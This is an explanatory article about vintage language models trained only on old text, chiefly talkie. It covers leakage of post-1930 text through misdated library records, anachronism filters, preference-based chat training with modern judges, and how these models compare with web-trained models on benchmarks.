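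The team accepted the older OCR systems' wrong letters, which make a vintage model slightly worse, to avoid invented facts that can ruin an experiment. A historian would usually choose the more accurate system and check important passages against the scan, but nobody can check 260 billion tokens this way. The team is developing its own OCR system for later models.

### Wrong dates in library catalogues

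Temporal leakage would occur even with perfect transcription, because the easiest way to exclude later text is to rely on the date in a library's catalogue, which is often missing or misleading. The standard record has room for two dates and a code for what they mean. The Library of Congress' *008* (2026), part of a widely used cataloguing standard, lists the codes. One code means that the record gives the dates of both a reprint and the original. A program that used the original's date for a 1955 reprint would let in whatever the publisher had added in 1955.

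Cargnelutti and colleagues could find a usable date for only 68% of Harvard's collection. Some records had no date, and others had one with missing digits, such as "18uu" for an unknown year in the nineteenth century. The remainder also included periodicals, whose catalogue dates usually cover the publication's whole run. Every volume of a journal that ran from 1882 to 1931 would therefore be listed under those two years.

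Luo and colleagues made a serious dating error when building TypewriterLM. They took the first date in each Harvard record as the date of the volume. That is correct for most books, but for a serial it is the year the series began. Later volumes of any serial that began before 1913 could therefore pass the filter, whatever year they were published. Luo and colleagues discovered the problem when the model answered questions about events after 1913, which its training text should not have covered.

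One answer gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues identified a potential source in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The match is imperfect because the model gave the date as 27 November and the volume gives 18 October. An early version of the model also stated that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation. The researchers identified the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which has appeared since 1789, as a potential source. They have not found the source of a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

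Both of the traced volumes are US government publications, which are in the public domain whatever their age, so a copyright check does not keep out later ones. A filter that checked both copyright and the first catalogue date would still have accepted a volume of the *Journal* from long after 1964.

talkie may have the same problem, since it uses the same Harvard text and catalogue data and its corpus includes periodicals and scientific journals. Levine and colleagues mention documents with faulty dates as a source of leakage but do not explain how they dated serials. One safe method is to use the date of each issue. In Hla's corpus, an item from the *Vermont Phœnix*, a newspaper that ran from 1834 to 1955, has its own year, 1885, next to the dates of the full run. Harvard's records often lack this information. A developer could drop every volume without a reliable date, but this would remove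 up to a third of the collection, including most of the journals.

### Later additions to old books

Even a correctly dated volume can contain text from different periods. An edition of a Victorian novel may have an introduction by a twentieth-century critic, or an editor's footnotes about events after the author's death. Libraries also add ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. Luo and colleagues removed these from their scans, along with web addresses added during digital processing.

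Such additions are usually short compared with the book, so they are easy to miss and hard to remove. They may also be especially harmful, because an introduction is where a later writer explains what happened next. A 1950 preface to a 1919 book on the peace settlement would probably mention that the peace had failed, which could give the model the answer to a question a researcher wanted to ask it.

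In August 2026, too late for talkie, Lowry-Duda and colleagues released a version of the Harvard collection that could help. They trained a program to separate each book's main text from its front and back matter, such as title pages, forewords and indexes, which it recognised with 97% accuracy. They label this material instead of deleting it, so the maker of a vintage model could leave out all forewords. This would also remove many genuine ones, including authors' own prefaces. Footnotes would remain, since they appear on the same pages as the main text.

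### How the anachronism filter works

The talkie team tried to catch both misdated documents and later additions with a classifier based on n-grams, which are sequences of *n* words. "Ruby slippers" is an n-gram of two words. The idea is that some phrases are far more common in later text, so a document with many of them probably dates from after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues have not published the formula, but a simple filter of this type could give each phrase the following score:

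score = log₂(frequency after 1930 / frequency before 1931)

A phrase scores 0 if it is equally common in both periods, 1 if it is twice as common in later text, and −1 if it is half as common in later text. For example, a copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* might have a catalogue date of 1900 but include a one-page preface about the 1939 film. The frequencies below are invented.

| Phrase in the preface | Uses per billion words before 1931 | Uses per billion words after 1930 | Score |
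|---|---|---|---|
| "Judy Garland" | 1 | 1,024 | +10 |
| "ruby slippers" | 2 | 128 | +6 |
| "silver shoes" | 64 | 32 | −1 |
| "said Dorothy" | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Garland took that name only in the 1930s, so a filter would normally use a small minimum frequency to avoid dividing by zero. The four scores add up to 15. If the page has 300 two-word phrases and the others score 0, the page's average score is 15/300 = 0.05. A filter with a threshold of 0.01 would reject the page.

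talkie's filter, however, worked on whole documents. The novel has about 40,000 words, so if its other phrases also score 0, the average for the book is 15/40,000, or about 0.0004. This is far below the threshold, and the book stays in the corpus with its preface. A document filter of this kind is much better at finding a whole book from 1960 with the wrong date than a page from 1960 in an old book.

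Lowering the threshold would catch more of these pages but would also remove old documents that use later-sounding language. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a novel published in 1914, and a filter that only counts phrases would treat that term as strong evidence of a date after 1945. It would probably also remove early articles about television and space travel. A strict filter could therefore remove the most far-sighted writing of the period, and the model would seem worse at anticipating the future than a well-read person of 1930.

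The method also has trouble with later events whose names are made up of familiar words. Thousands of texts from before 1931 used "President Roosevelt" to mean Theodore Roosevelt, who held the office from 1901 to 1909. "A new deal" was an ordinary expression, and people had long written about united nations and divisions in Germany. These phrases would score much lower than "Judy Garland", although a document containing them might reveal much more about the world after 1930.

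### What got through

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the filter failed in several places. When they asked talkie who was president in 1936 and what laws he had signed, it replied that Franklin D. Roosevelt had been president from 1933 to 1937. It named the National Recovery Act, which it dated to 1933, and the Agricultural Adjustment and Emergency Banking Acts, which it dated to 1935. The caption credits this answer to the 13-billion-parameter talkie, but the text presents it as an example of the knowledge in an earlier 7-billion-parameter model. They then write that the larger model is "additionally aware" of some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, which implies that both models had learned about Roosevelt.

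The mistakes in the answer suggest where it came from. Congress passed all three measures in 1933, and Roosevelt remained president until he died in 1945. The answer ends his presidency in 1937, when his first term expired. A model trained on a modern encyclopedia would probably have included his later terms. The answer more likely came from a few documents from the mid-1930s, perhaps volumes of a serial with an earlier catalogue date. Such documents can't explain every leak, because only text from the 1940s or later could have described the United Nations or the division of Germany. The team has not published the sources of any of these leaks.

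The larger model's knowledge of later events also suggests that leakage can become more visible as models grow. A larger model usually retains more from rare passages, so a few documents containing later text might affect it even if they had no noticeable effect on a smaller one. But Levine and colleagues do not say whether the two models had the same training text, so the extra knowledge might instead have come from extra documents. They are working on more advanced classifiers for future versions.

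### An outside test with 1,744 events

These examples show that some later text got through, but not how much. In June 2026 Luo and colleagues published a broader test, HISTORY-EVENT, and used it on talkie and several other vintage models. They started with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and removed those whose descriptions included a year. They then kept only events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could date and explain correctly. This left 1,744 events, 719 from before talkie's cutoff and 1,025 from after it.

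The researchers gave each model a short description of an event and asked what it was and when it happened. Gemini graded the answers. The strict criterion required the right year and at least one correct fact that was not in the question. The relaxed criterion required only the additional fact. For events before the cutoff, a high score indicates good historical knowledge. For later events, any correct answer may mean that later text leaked into the training data.

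| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| talkie, base model | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, best chat version | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

talkie's chat version knew far more about the past than the other models. It did not give a single strictly correct answer about a later event, and about nine of its 1,025 answers met the relaxed criterion. Some of those nine may have been lucky guesses. A model that reads a description of a treaty can often add a plausible detail, such as the name of a country that signed it. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the relaxed score as an upper bound on recall and the strict score as a lower bound.

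This is encouraging, but it does not show that talkie's training text was clean. The test can find a leak only if the model can recall what it has read, and the base model recalled only 2.9% of earlier events, most of which must have appeared many times in its training text. Suppose 30 of the later events had leaked and each model remembered them as well as it remembered earlier events. The chat version should then have answered about ten of them correctly, and a score of zero would be very unlikely. The base model should have answered about one correctly and would have scored zero about 40% of the time, so its score of zero is weak evidence that the text was clean.

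The calculation is too generous even for the chat version. Thousands of books and newspapers discuss the French Revolution or the First World War, while a leaked event might appear in only one or two misdated volumes. A model is much less likely to learn a fact that appears only once or twice in its training text, so talkie's could mention many of the 1,025 later events even if talkie can't answer questions about them.

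One question per event is not enough to establish that a model knows nothing about it. In the run that Luo and colleagues report in the table, none of talkie's answers about later events met the strict criterion, yet the team had already found that talkie knew something about Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. The result also depends partly on the particular run. In an earlier run of the same test, the chat version answered that the New Deal had begun in 1933, which Luo and colleagues include among their examples of leakage.

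Talkie's two versions probably differ mainly because of the form of the test, since only the chat version had learned to answer questions. This could also explain the chat version's higher relaxed score for later events, although modern influence through its chat training is another possible cause. The test is also limited because Gemini both chose the events and graded the answers. The results would not show a leak about an obscure court case or a local election.

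Kocur's work on pre-1918 Polish suggests a way to test a cutoff without relying on recall. Kocur placed words from the period and words from after 1918 in matching sentences, then compared the probabilities that vintage and modern models assigned to them. The largest vintage model gave the period words higher probabilities than the modern models did, and the later words lower ones. This kind of comparison can reveal a general shift towards modern language even if the model can't answer questions about modern events, but it would miss a single leaked fact. Luo and colleagues obtained similar evidence for talkie by measuring how improbable descriptions of events before and after its cutoff were under the model.

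### Is a vintage model "contamination-free by construction"?

Training only on old text would guarantee that a vintage model had not seen the answers to a modern test if every document had the right date, nobody had added anything to it later, and the transcription contained only what was on the page. Developers can't meet these conditions at the scale of talkie's corpus, so they reduce the amount of later text and then have to estimate how much remains.

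Even a very good filter lets a lot of later text through. If only one token in 10,000 came from after 1930, talkie would have been trained on 26 million tokens of later text, or about 110 books at the Harvard collection's average of about 230,000 tokens per volume. The real figure is unknown. Kocur removed post-1918 text from the Polish corpus, measured how much was left, and published a report on each cleaning step, but the talkie team has not released a comparable estimate.

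Whether the remaining later text matters depends on the experiment. A leaked volume from 1936 or 1946 doesn't affect a test of Python programming, and the team could avoid the most likely sources of Python code by leaving out the Common Pile's collections of code and online discussions. But a misdated serial can be from almost any year, as the leak from the *Journal of the House* shows.

Tests of invention, such as whether a vintage model could arrive at Sikorsky's helicopter or Carlson's xerography, are more vulnerable to leaks of later text. A developer can easily exclude the inventors' own patents, which carry exact dates. It's much harder to exclude every engineering journal from the following decades that described how the machines worked, because journals have the least reliable catalogue dates. An n-gram filter might also miss an article that explained a helicopter's rotor in words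 that were all common in 1930.

Leakage casts more doubt on talkie's successes than on its failures. A leaked article about helicopters would only make it easier for talkie to reinvent one, so it couldn't explain a failure. But if talkie succeeded, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that it had read the answer. The best way to find out would be to search the unpublished training text for descriptions of similar machines.

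## Teaching the model to converse without modern examples

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model by training it on ready-made collections of requests and replies. Levine and colleagues rejected these collections because they would "bake in anachronistic knowledge, style, and expectations" about chat assistants.

A filter can remove some facts from after 1930, for instance by deleting an exchange about the polio vaccine, but modern style is harder to remove. A reply that explains how to bake bread may contain nothing unknown in 1900 and still open by praising the question, list the steps in bullet points and end by offering more help. A model trained on thousands of such replies would talk like a chatbot of the 2020s.

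Conversations from the period are hard to find in bulk, as Venturella had learned with Mr. Chatterbox. The talkie team instead looked for old books whose layout already pairs a topic with an explanation.

### Question-and-answer pairs from old manuals

The team used etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. The sources include *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859) and *Henley's Twentieth Century Formulas* (1914), a book of practical knowledge. These books' regular structure makes it fairly easy to extract pairs of requests and responses. For example, a cookbook gives the name of a dish and then the method, so the name can become a request for the recipe.

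In an invented example, an etiquette manual has the heading "Gentlemen's Calls" above the sentence "A gentleman should not call upon a lady oftener than once a fortnight." A program separates the heading from the text below it. The heading becomes a request, such as "How often may a gentleman call upon a lady?", and the sentence becomes the reply. The program then joins the two with markers that show who is speaking. *talkie 1930 13b it mlx 8bit*, a community conversion of the chat version, documents talkie's format, in which one marker opens the user's message, another closes it and a third opens the assistant's reply.

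Fine-tuning on these pairs uses the same penalty as the original training, but developers usually count it only for the tokens of the reply. The model must learn to give a high probability to the manual's sentence when it follows the question about gentlemen's calls, but it does not have to predict the question itself. Over many pairs, it learns that an answer follows the assistant's marker.

The finished model can sound very much like its sources. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) prints a sample exchange in which talkie says a gentleman may shake hands on parting but "must not prolong his visit unnecessarily". The base model was probably trained on many etiquette manuals too, so fine-tuning may have taught it when to use this style more than the style itself.

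Modern influence at this stage comes mainly from the requests. Levine and colleagues do not say whether they used fixed rules or a modern model to write them, or how many pairs they made. Their choice of books also matters because reference books contain confident advice and few admissions of ignorance. A model that learns to converse from them may answer everything in the same assured tone.

### Learning from Claude's preferences

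Manuals contain no examples of summarising a document the user supplies, or of a conversation in which a question depends on the one before it. For tasks like these, the team generated artificial prompts and had talkie answer them. A modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the answers, and the team trained talkie to give answers more like the ones Claude rated higher.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the training method, usually called DPO. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used its scores as rewards, but DPO doesn't need a second model.

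The derivation starts by assuming that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward, r(x, y). The probability that a judge prefers one answer, y_w, to another, y_l, depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. Training should raise the rewards without moving the model too far from its starting point, since a model that pursues rewards alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Rafailov and colleagues use a known exact solution to this trade-off and rearrange it to give the reward:

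r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how strongly training holds the two together. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to calculate. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out when we subtract one reward from the other. This leaves a loss that contains only quantities the two models can supply:

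loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

| Symbol | Meaning in talkie's training |
|---|---|
| x | a prompt, such as a request to summarise a document |
| y_w | the answer that Claude preferred |
| y_l | the answer that Claude rejected |
| π | talkie during training |
| π_ref | a fixed copy of talkie, normally from before this stage |
| β | a setting that keeps talkie closer to the fixed copy when it is larger |
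| σ | the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability |

At the start, talkie and the fixed copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then makes the preferred answer 20 times as probable and the rejected one a twentieth as probable, with β at 0.1, the expression in the brackets is 0.1 × (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.6, and the loss falls to about 0.44. The change in the model can be small, because making each token in a 100-token answer about 3% more probable makes the whole answer roughly 20 times as probable.

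The correction is larger when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model's writing degenerate.

In the original method, developers can collect all the comparisons before training. The talkie team used an online version, which collects new comparisons as the model changes, so that the judge evaluates the model's current mistakes. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a form in which the current model writes two answers to each prompt and another language model picks one. The experiments in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) used 16 answers per prompt and began each round with the model from the previous round. The talkie report doesn't give the number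 of answers or the value of β.

During this training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Claude rated responses to prompts that the team had kept out of training, so talkie could not have improved merely by memorising answers. But the team had trained talkie to earn high ratings from Claude, so part of the gain may reflect Claude's preferences. The team reports no comparable score for how well talkie's answers fit the period.

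### How a mild preference becomes a habit

The clearest sign of Claude's influence was that the earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie finished this stage "speaking in listicles" (articles written as lists). A person in 1930 would be unlikely to have answered every question with a list, although Victorian cookbooks and etiquette manuals are full of them.

DPO can turn a judge's slight preference into a model's strong habit. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are lists and that the judge prefers a list to equally good prose 60% of the time. This corresponds to a difference in reward of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The exact solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), apart from a constant. With β at 0.1, the odds of a list increase by a factor of about 58, and lists make up 54% of the answers. If the developer repeats the process with the new model as the fixed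 copy, the share exceeds 98%. Real training usually stops short of the exact solution.

The same process can change the model's opinions. N8Programs made *talkie-box*, an unofficial chat version, by training talkie's base model on answers that Claude preferred, and deliberately gave it slightly more modern preferences. As a result, it may adopt the views of a 1930s progressive. The official team had no such aim, but Claude could have favoured these views without being asked. This matters for any experiment that treats the chat version's values as those of its old training text.

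Less information about later events can reach talkie if Claude only chooses between two answers, because each comparison provides at most one bit of information and none of Claude's own words enter talkie's training replies. Claude could still reward a lucky guess. If talkie wrote one answer predicting a second world war and another predicting lasting peace, a judge trained on later text might prefer the first, and enough comparisons of this kind would teach talkie something about the future.

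### Conversations with Claude Opus

The team finished with another round of fine-tuning to remove "persistent rough edges" in talkie's conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, a different Claude model, held long exchanges with talkie, and the team trained talkie on a selection of them, including its own replies. They selected these by rejection sampling, which means generating more examples than needed and discarding those below some standard.

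Modern text enters more directly here, because Claude wrote half of each conversation. If Claude mentioned television as an ordinary household object and talkie took up the idea, talkie's own replies would contain modern knowledge. A careful selection would discard such an exchange, but Levine and colleagues do not describe their selection criteria. Even if training penalised errors only in talkie's replies, the model would learn to respond to a modern user's questions and manners.

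Willison has long looked for what he calls "vegan" models, trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text. He thinks talkie's base model qualifies but the chat version, which he says "isn't entirely pure", does not.

The effect on talkie's factual knowledge seems to have been small. Luo and colleagues measured how improbable descriptions of historical events were under the model, in bits per byte of text. Events before the cutoff averaged 1.138 for the base model and 1.320 for the chat version, while later events averaged 1.605 and 1.870. Both averages rose by about 16%, so chat training made talkie worse at predicting this kind of text but did not make later events more predictable relative to earlier ones. If talkie had learned a great deal about the later twentieth century from Claude, the gap should have narrowed. However, the averages are too coarse to reveal a few leaked facts, and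 they do not measure changes in values.

### Could a vintage model be the judge?

Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". They hope to use their vintage base models as judges instead as those models grow. Developers could, for example, show such a model a request and two answers, add "The better answer is the", and compare the probabilities of "first" and "second" as the next word.

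One difficulty is that vintage models are still weak. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, talkie's base model scored 35.6% on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, most of which have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A judge that can't tell which of two explanations is correct may prefer the longer or more elegant one.

Research in another field suggests that an unreliable judge can still be of some use. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) used a language model to compare attempts at control tasks. Early in training, the model had trouble telling the attempts apart, and its many false verdicts harmed the reward model trained on them. The researchers therefore asked for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the attempts, and kept it only if both answers agreed.

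Suppose a vintage judge picks the better answer 60% of the time, and its errors in the two orders are independent. It will be right both times in 36% of comparisons and wrong both times in 16%. Discarding the comparisons where its two choices disagree leaves about half, of which 69% are right. This is a useful improvement, and talkie can write as many new answers as the developer has the compute to generate. But reversing the order doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as always choosing the longer answer, because the judge will make the same choice both times.

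A vintage judge can therefore probably help with simple judgments, such as whether an answer addresses the question. It is much less likely to teach a skill it lacks, such as checking a summary against a long document. Its preferences would come from the right period, but DPO could pass on a preference for wordy Victorian prose as easily as one for lists.

### Answers limited to the words of the source

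In June 2026, Luo and colleagues published a stricter method, which they used for their 7-billion-parameter TypewriterLM. They argue that removing later facts or telling a modern model to imitate old language is not enough, because modern word choices remain. Their rule, lexical grounding, restricts every answer to the vocabulary of a particular old passage.

Every word of the answer must belong to V(*p*) ∪ A, where V(*p*) is the set of words in the source passage *p* and A is a short list of grammatical words such as "the", "thou" and "this". Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. A program discards answers that break either rule, but it tolerates some differences in word form and some OCR errors, such as words run together.

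If the source is the sentence about gentlemen's calls, "A gentleman should call once a fortnight" would pass, but "A gentleman should visit every two weeks" would fail because "visit", "two" and "weeks" are not in the source. Because the rule controls only vocabulary, "A gentleman should call upon a lady oftener than once a fortnight" would also pass even though it reverses the advice, so other checks are needed for meaning.

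Luo and colleagues first made a set of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. They used a language model to rank candidate answers for quality and for whether they made sense without the source text, and kept the best. Claude Opus wrote a question for each answer, and human reviewers checked the questions for later knowledge. One version of the set also has 30 longer dialogues. Half come from old catechisms and literary works, including some by Lucian and Dickens. The other half come from British parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the assistant's replies copied word for word.

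They then took their own base model, trained on old text, and used the 1,000 pairs to teach it to write a question for a given answer. It wrote questions for a large collection of grounded answers from old passages. A language model then removed the incoherent pairs, leaving 287,860. Modern models still influenced the result, since one wrote the 1,000 questions used for training and another chose which pairs to keep. But TypewriterLM did not learn at either stage from a modern model's freely written answers or from a modern model's preferences between TypewriterLM's own answers.

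### What the stricter method cost

Luo and colleagues compared the chat versions of TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 on 388 prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. They used only prompts that a model trained on old text alone could plausibly answer. GPT-1900's chat training used answers that a modern model had written freely. GPT-4o-mini, a modern model, chose between the two models' answers. TypewriterLM won 43.4% of the comparisons after training on the small set and 45.1% after training on the large one.

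These results are close to even, but TypewriterLM should have had an advantage because it has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900 and its base model scored about four percentage points higher on HellaSwag. The strict method therefore probably made TypewriterLM less helpful than it could have been. The size of this effect is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini may favor answers that resemble those of modern models, which GPT-1900 was trained to imitate.

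IFEval results don't depend on a judge's taste, because a program can check whether the model followed each instruction, such as a minimum number of words. Under strict grading, talkie followed only about a fifth of the individual instructions, so its rating of 3.4 from Claude evidently did not mean that it could reliably meet explicit requirements. GPT-1900 did no better, and Luo and colleagues describe TypewriterLM's performance as competitive with both.

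The strict method's effect on the underlying model depended heavily on how the researchers applied it. The next table gives the average surprisingness, in bits per byte, of events before each model's cutoff. A large change suggests that chat training moved the model away from what it had learned.

| Model and chat training | Base model | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, manuals and Claude's feedback | 1.138 | 1.320 |
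| GPT-1900, answers from a modern model | 1.455 | 1.541 |
| TypewriterLM, small set | 1.235 | 1.958 |
| TypewriterLM, large set | 1.235 | 1.227 |

Luo and colleagues had expected a small set to limit this kind of drift, but it produced by far the largest change, probably because the model went through it 15 times and the large set only once. The large set, made up of automatically generated pairs, left the model's predictions almost unchanged and did slightly better on AlpacaEval.

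None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the chat training method, because talkie is also larger than TypewriterLM and had more training text and a later cutoff. A fairer test would train talkie's base model on the pairs released by Luo and colleagues and compare the result with the official chat version. Both would start with the same knowledge of the past, so differences in their answers could be attributed to their chat training.

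## How talkie compares with the same model trained on the web

Levine and colleagues used the modern twin to measure how much of talkie's performance depends on the text it learned from.

### Same design, different text

The twin was trained on web pages from FineWeb but has the same architecture and training compute as talkie, according to notes the talkie-lm account posted on Hugging Face. The architecture is the network's layout, such as the number and width of its layers.

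The team has not published a figure for the compute, so the total of roughly 2 × 10²² operations is an estimate based on the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The rule counts one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and four operations to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The estimate assumes that each model went through its 260 billion tokens once. If 260 billion is the size of the collection and training covered it twice, the true figure is about double. The charts from Levine and colleagues run to about 10²² operations, which fits the estimate but is too coarse to rule out a second pass. The comparison between the models doesn't depend on the exact figure, as long as it is the same for both.

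Because the two models have the same design and compute, any large difference between them should come from their training text. But talkie's text is older, covers other subjects, uses another style and contains OCR errors. It may also contain fewer words, because a garbled word takes up more tokens. If old text needed 1.5 tokens per word and web text 1.3, for example, talkie would have been trained on about 173 billion words and the web-trained twin on 200 billion. Comparing the two models therefore measures the total effect of replacing web text with old text, but not how much each of these differences contributes.

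### Close on language and numbers, behind on knowledge

The team sorted standard tests into three groups and plotted each model's average accuracy against training compute. Talkie performed about as well as the twin on language understanding and numeracy, but much worse on knowledge. The report presents these results only as charts and does not name the tests in each group.

Some of the knowledge questions were an unfair test of talkie because they made no sense in 1930. For example, a model with that cutoff could not name the first person on the moon. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions, the knowledge gap between the two models fell by roughly half.

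A calculation with invented numbers shows what this implies. Suppose that the twin leads by 12 percentage points on the full set, that a quarter of the questions are anachronistic, and that the lead on the remaining three quarters is 6 points. The lead on the anachronistic questions, *g*, must then satisfy:

12 = 0.25 × *g* + 0.75 × 6

This gives a gap of 30 points, as would occur if the questions had four options, talkie guessed and got 25% right, and its web-trained twin got 55%. The anachronistic questions, a quarter of the total, would account for 7.5 of the 12 points. The other 4.5 would come from questions that a well-informed person in 1930 could have answered.

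The team doesn't explain how it decided which questions to remove. A filter based on the year 1930 is also still somewhat unfair to talkie, since most of its text is older. For example, Australia's parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1927. A question about the country's capital would pass the filter, but most of talkie's documents predate the move.

### Why does talkie know less?

Levine and colleagues suspect two causes for the remaining gap, poor transcription and a different mix of subjects.

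OCR errors run through the whole corpus, but they could harm talkie's knowledge more than its language or numeracy. Common words and constructions appear millions of times, so a model can learn them despite the errors. An obscure name or date may appear only five times, and if the OCR garbles three of those, the model has little left to learn from.

In the team's transcription experiment, cleaned OCR gave 68% of the learning efficiency of human transcription. This doesn't contradict the similar results on language. If the figure means a model needs about 1.5 times the compute to reach the same score, the loss would be hard to see on charts that cover a 100,000-fold range of compute.

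The mix of subjects matters because modern tests cover what modern people consider important. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but biologists paid them little attention until 1900. A question about Mendel is fair to a model with a 1930 cutoff, but the web-trained twin could learn the answer from many school websites. Most of the nineteenth-century science in talkie's corpus would not mention him. talkie may know a great deal about sermons, patent disputes and minor politicians, which standard tests don't ask about.

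An experiment could separate the two causes by varying them independently. It would need four training sets:

| | Clean text | Text with OCR errors |
|---|---|---|
| Old subjects | the old pages, transcribed accurately | the old pages, as talkie read them |
| Modern subjects | FineWeb | FineWeb with artificial errors |

To make the artificial errors realistic, researchers could compare OCR output with human transcriptions of the same pages and copy the pattern of mistakes. If the errors lowered the FineWeb model's knowledge score almost to talkie's level, poor transcription would be enough to explain the gap. If they made little difference, and a model trained on accurately transcribed old pages still scored low, the cause would more likely be the subjects the old texts cover. All four sets of text should contain the same number of words, and every model should answer the same questions.

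The models could be much smaller than talkie. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, so all four together would need just over 2% of talkie's compute. They would have to be large enough to do clearly better than guessing on the knowledge tests, because otherwise there would be no gap to explain.

### A test drawn from old books

*Chronologic* tested talkie and its web-trained twin on questions drawn from texts published between 1831 and 1930. The 866 questions come from 187 sources, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and novels. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897, and has one or more real answers from the period plus several wrong or anachronistic ones. The paper measured how often each model gave a real answer the highest probability.

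| Type of question | talkie, base model | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a missing phrase or sentence | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing a passage to fit a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

talkie came out ahead on all three, which is what the subject-matter explanation predicts. If bad transcription had simply made it a poor learner of facts, it should have trailed on the knowledge questions here too.

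Talkie's lead may have other causes. Many of the real answers are long enough that style affects their probability, so a modern model may give a higher probability to a wrong answer because it sounds more natural. Style matters less for short factual answers, but those scores don't measure knowledge alone either. By this method talkie also beat Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model, by 44.0% to 38.0%. When the models wrote their own answers to the knowledge questions, talkie's base model scored 20.3% and the chat version of the same Qwen model scored 50.2%. *Chronologic* does not report written answers from the twin.

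talkie may also have read the answers. The researchers took most of their sources from the Harvard collection, which is part of talkie's corpus, and the correct answers are nearly all word-for-word extracts. They checked four modern models for memorised passages and found none, but they did not report the same check for talkie. A fair version of the test would use books that the team had kept out of talkie's training.

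The same problem affects the twin on modern tests. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a modern model with public training data, for "semantic duplicates", texts that pose or solve the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from programming contests. No standard method of cleaning training data removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

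Such duplicates can also raise scores on test questions that have no duplicates in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning test, included at about the rate they estimated for real training data. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points, but scores on related tests mostly did not rise.

Part of the twin's lead in knowledge could come from such duplicates. The 10-point figure does not apply to the twin, because Olmo 3's data is not FineWeb and the increases came from extra training at the end. Estimating the effect would require searching the twin's 260 billion tokens for duplicates of the questions that Levine and colleagues used.

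### Outside scores, in modern and older English

Besides HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, Luo and colleagues tested talkie on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions. They compared it with the modern models GPT-2 XL (1.55 billion parameters) and Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters, from 2025).

| Base model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
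| Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

talkie did better than GPT-2 XL on the science questions and about the same on HellaSwag, with more than eight times as many parameters. Qwen3-4B beat it easily with less than a third as many. These comparisons give a rough idea of talkie's ability, but they don't isolate the effect of old text, because the three models also differ in design and in the amount of training. Luo and colleagues did not test the modern twin.

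They tried to separate the effects of a modern test's topics and its style, either of which can put an old model at a disadvantage. They first used keywords to remove HellaSwag questions that required knowledge from after 1800, which left 5,362 questions about such things as cooking, fishing and family life. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of these in older prose, with the same subject and difficulty, to make a set of 2,048 questions. For instance, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

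| Base model | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Removing modern topics made a significant difference only for talkie. Its overall gain looks small because the researchers kept more than half of the questions. Based on the two averages, talkie must have scored about 48.2% on the removed questions and 51.2% on the rest.

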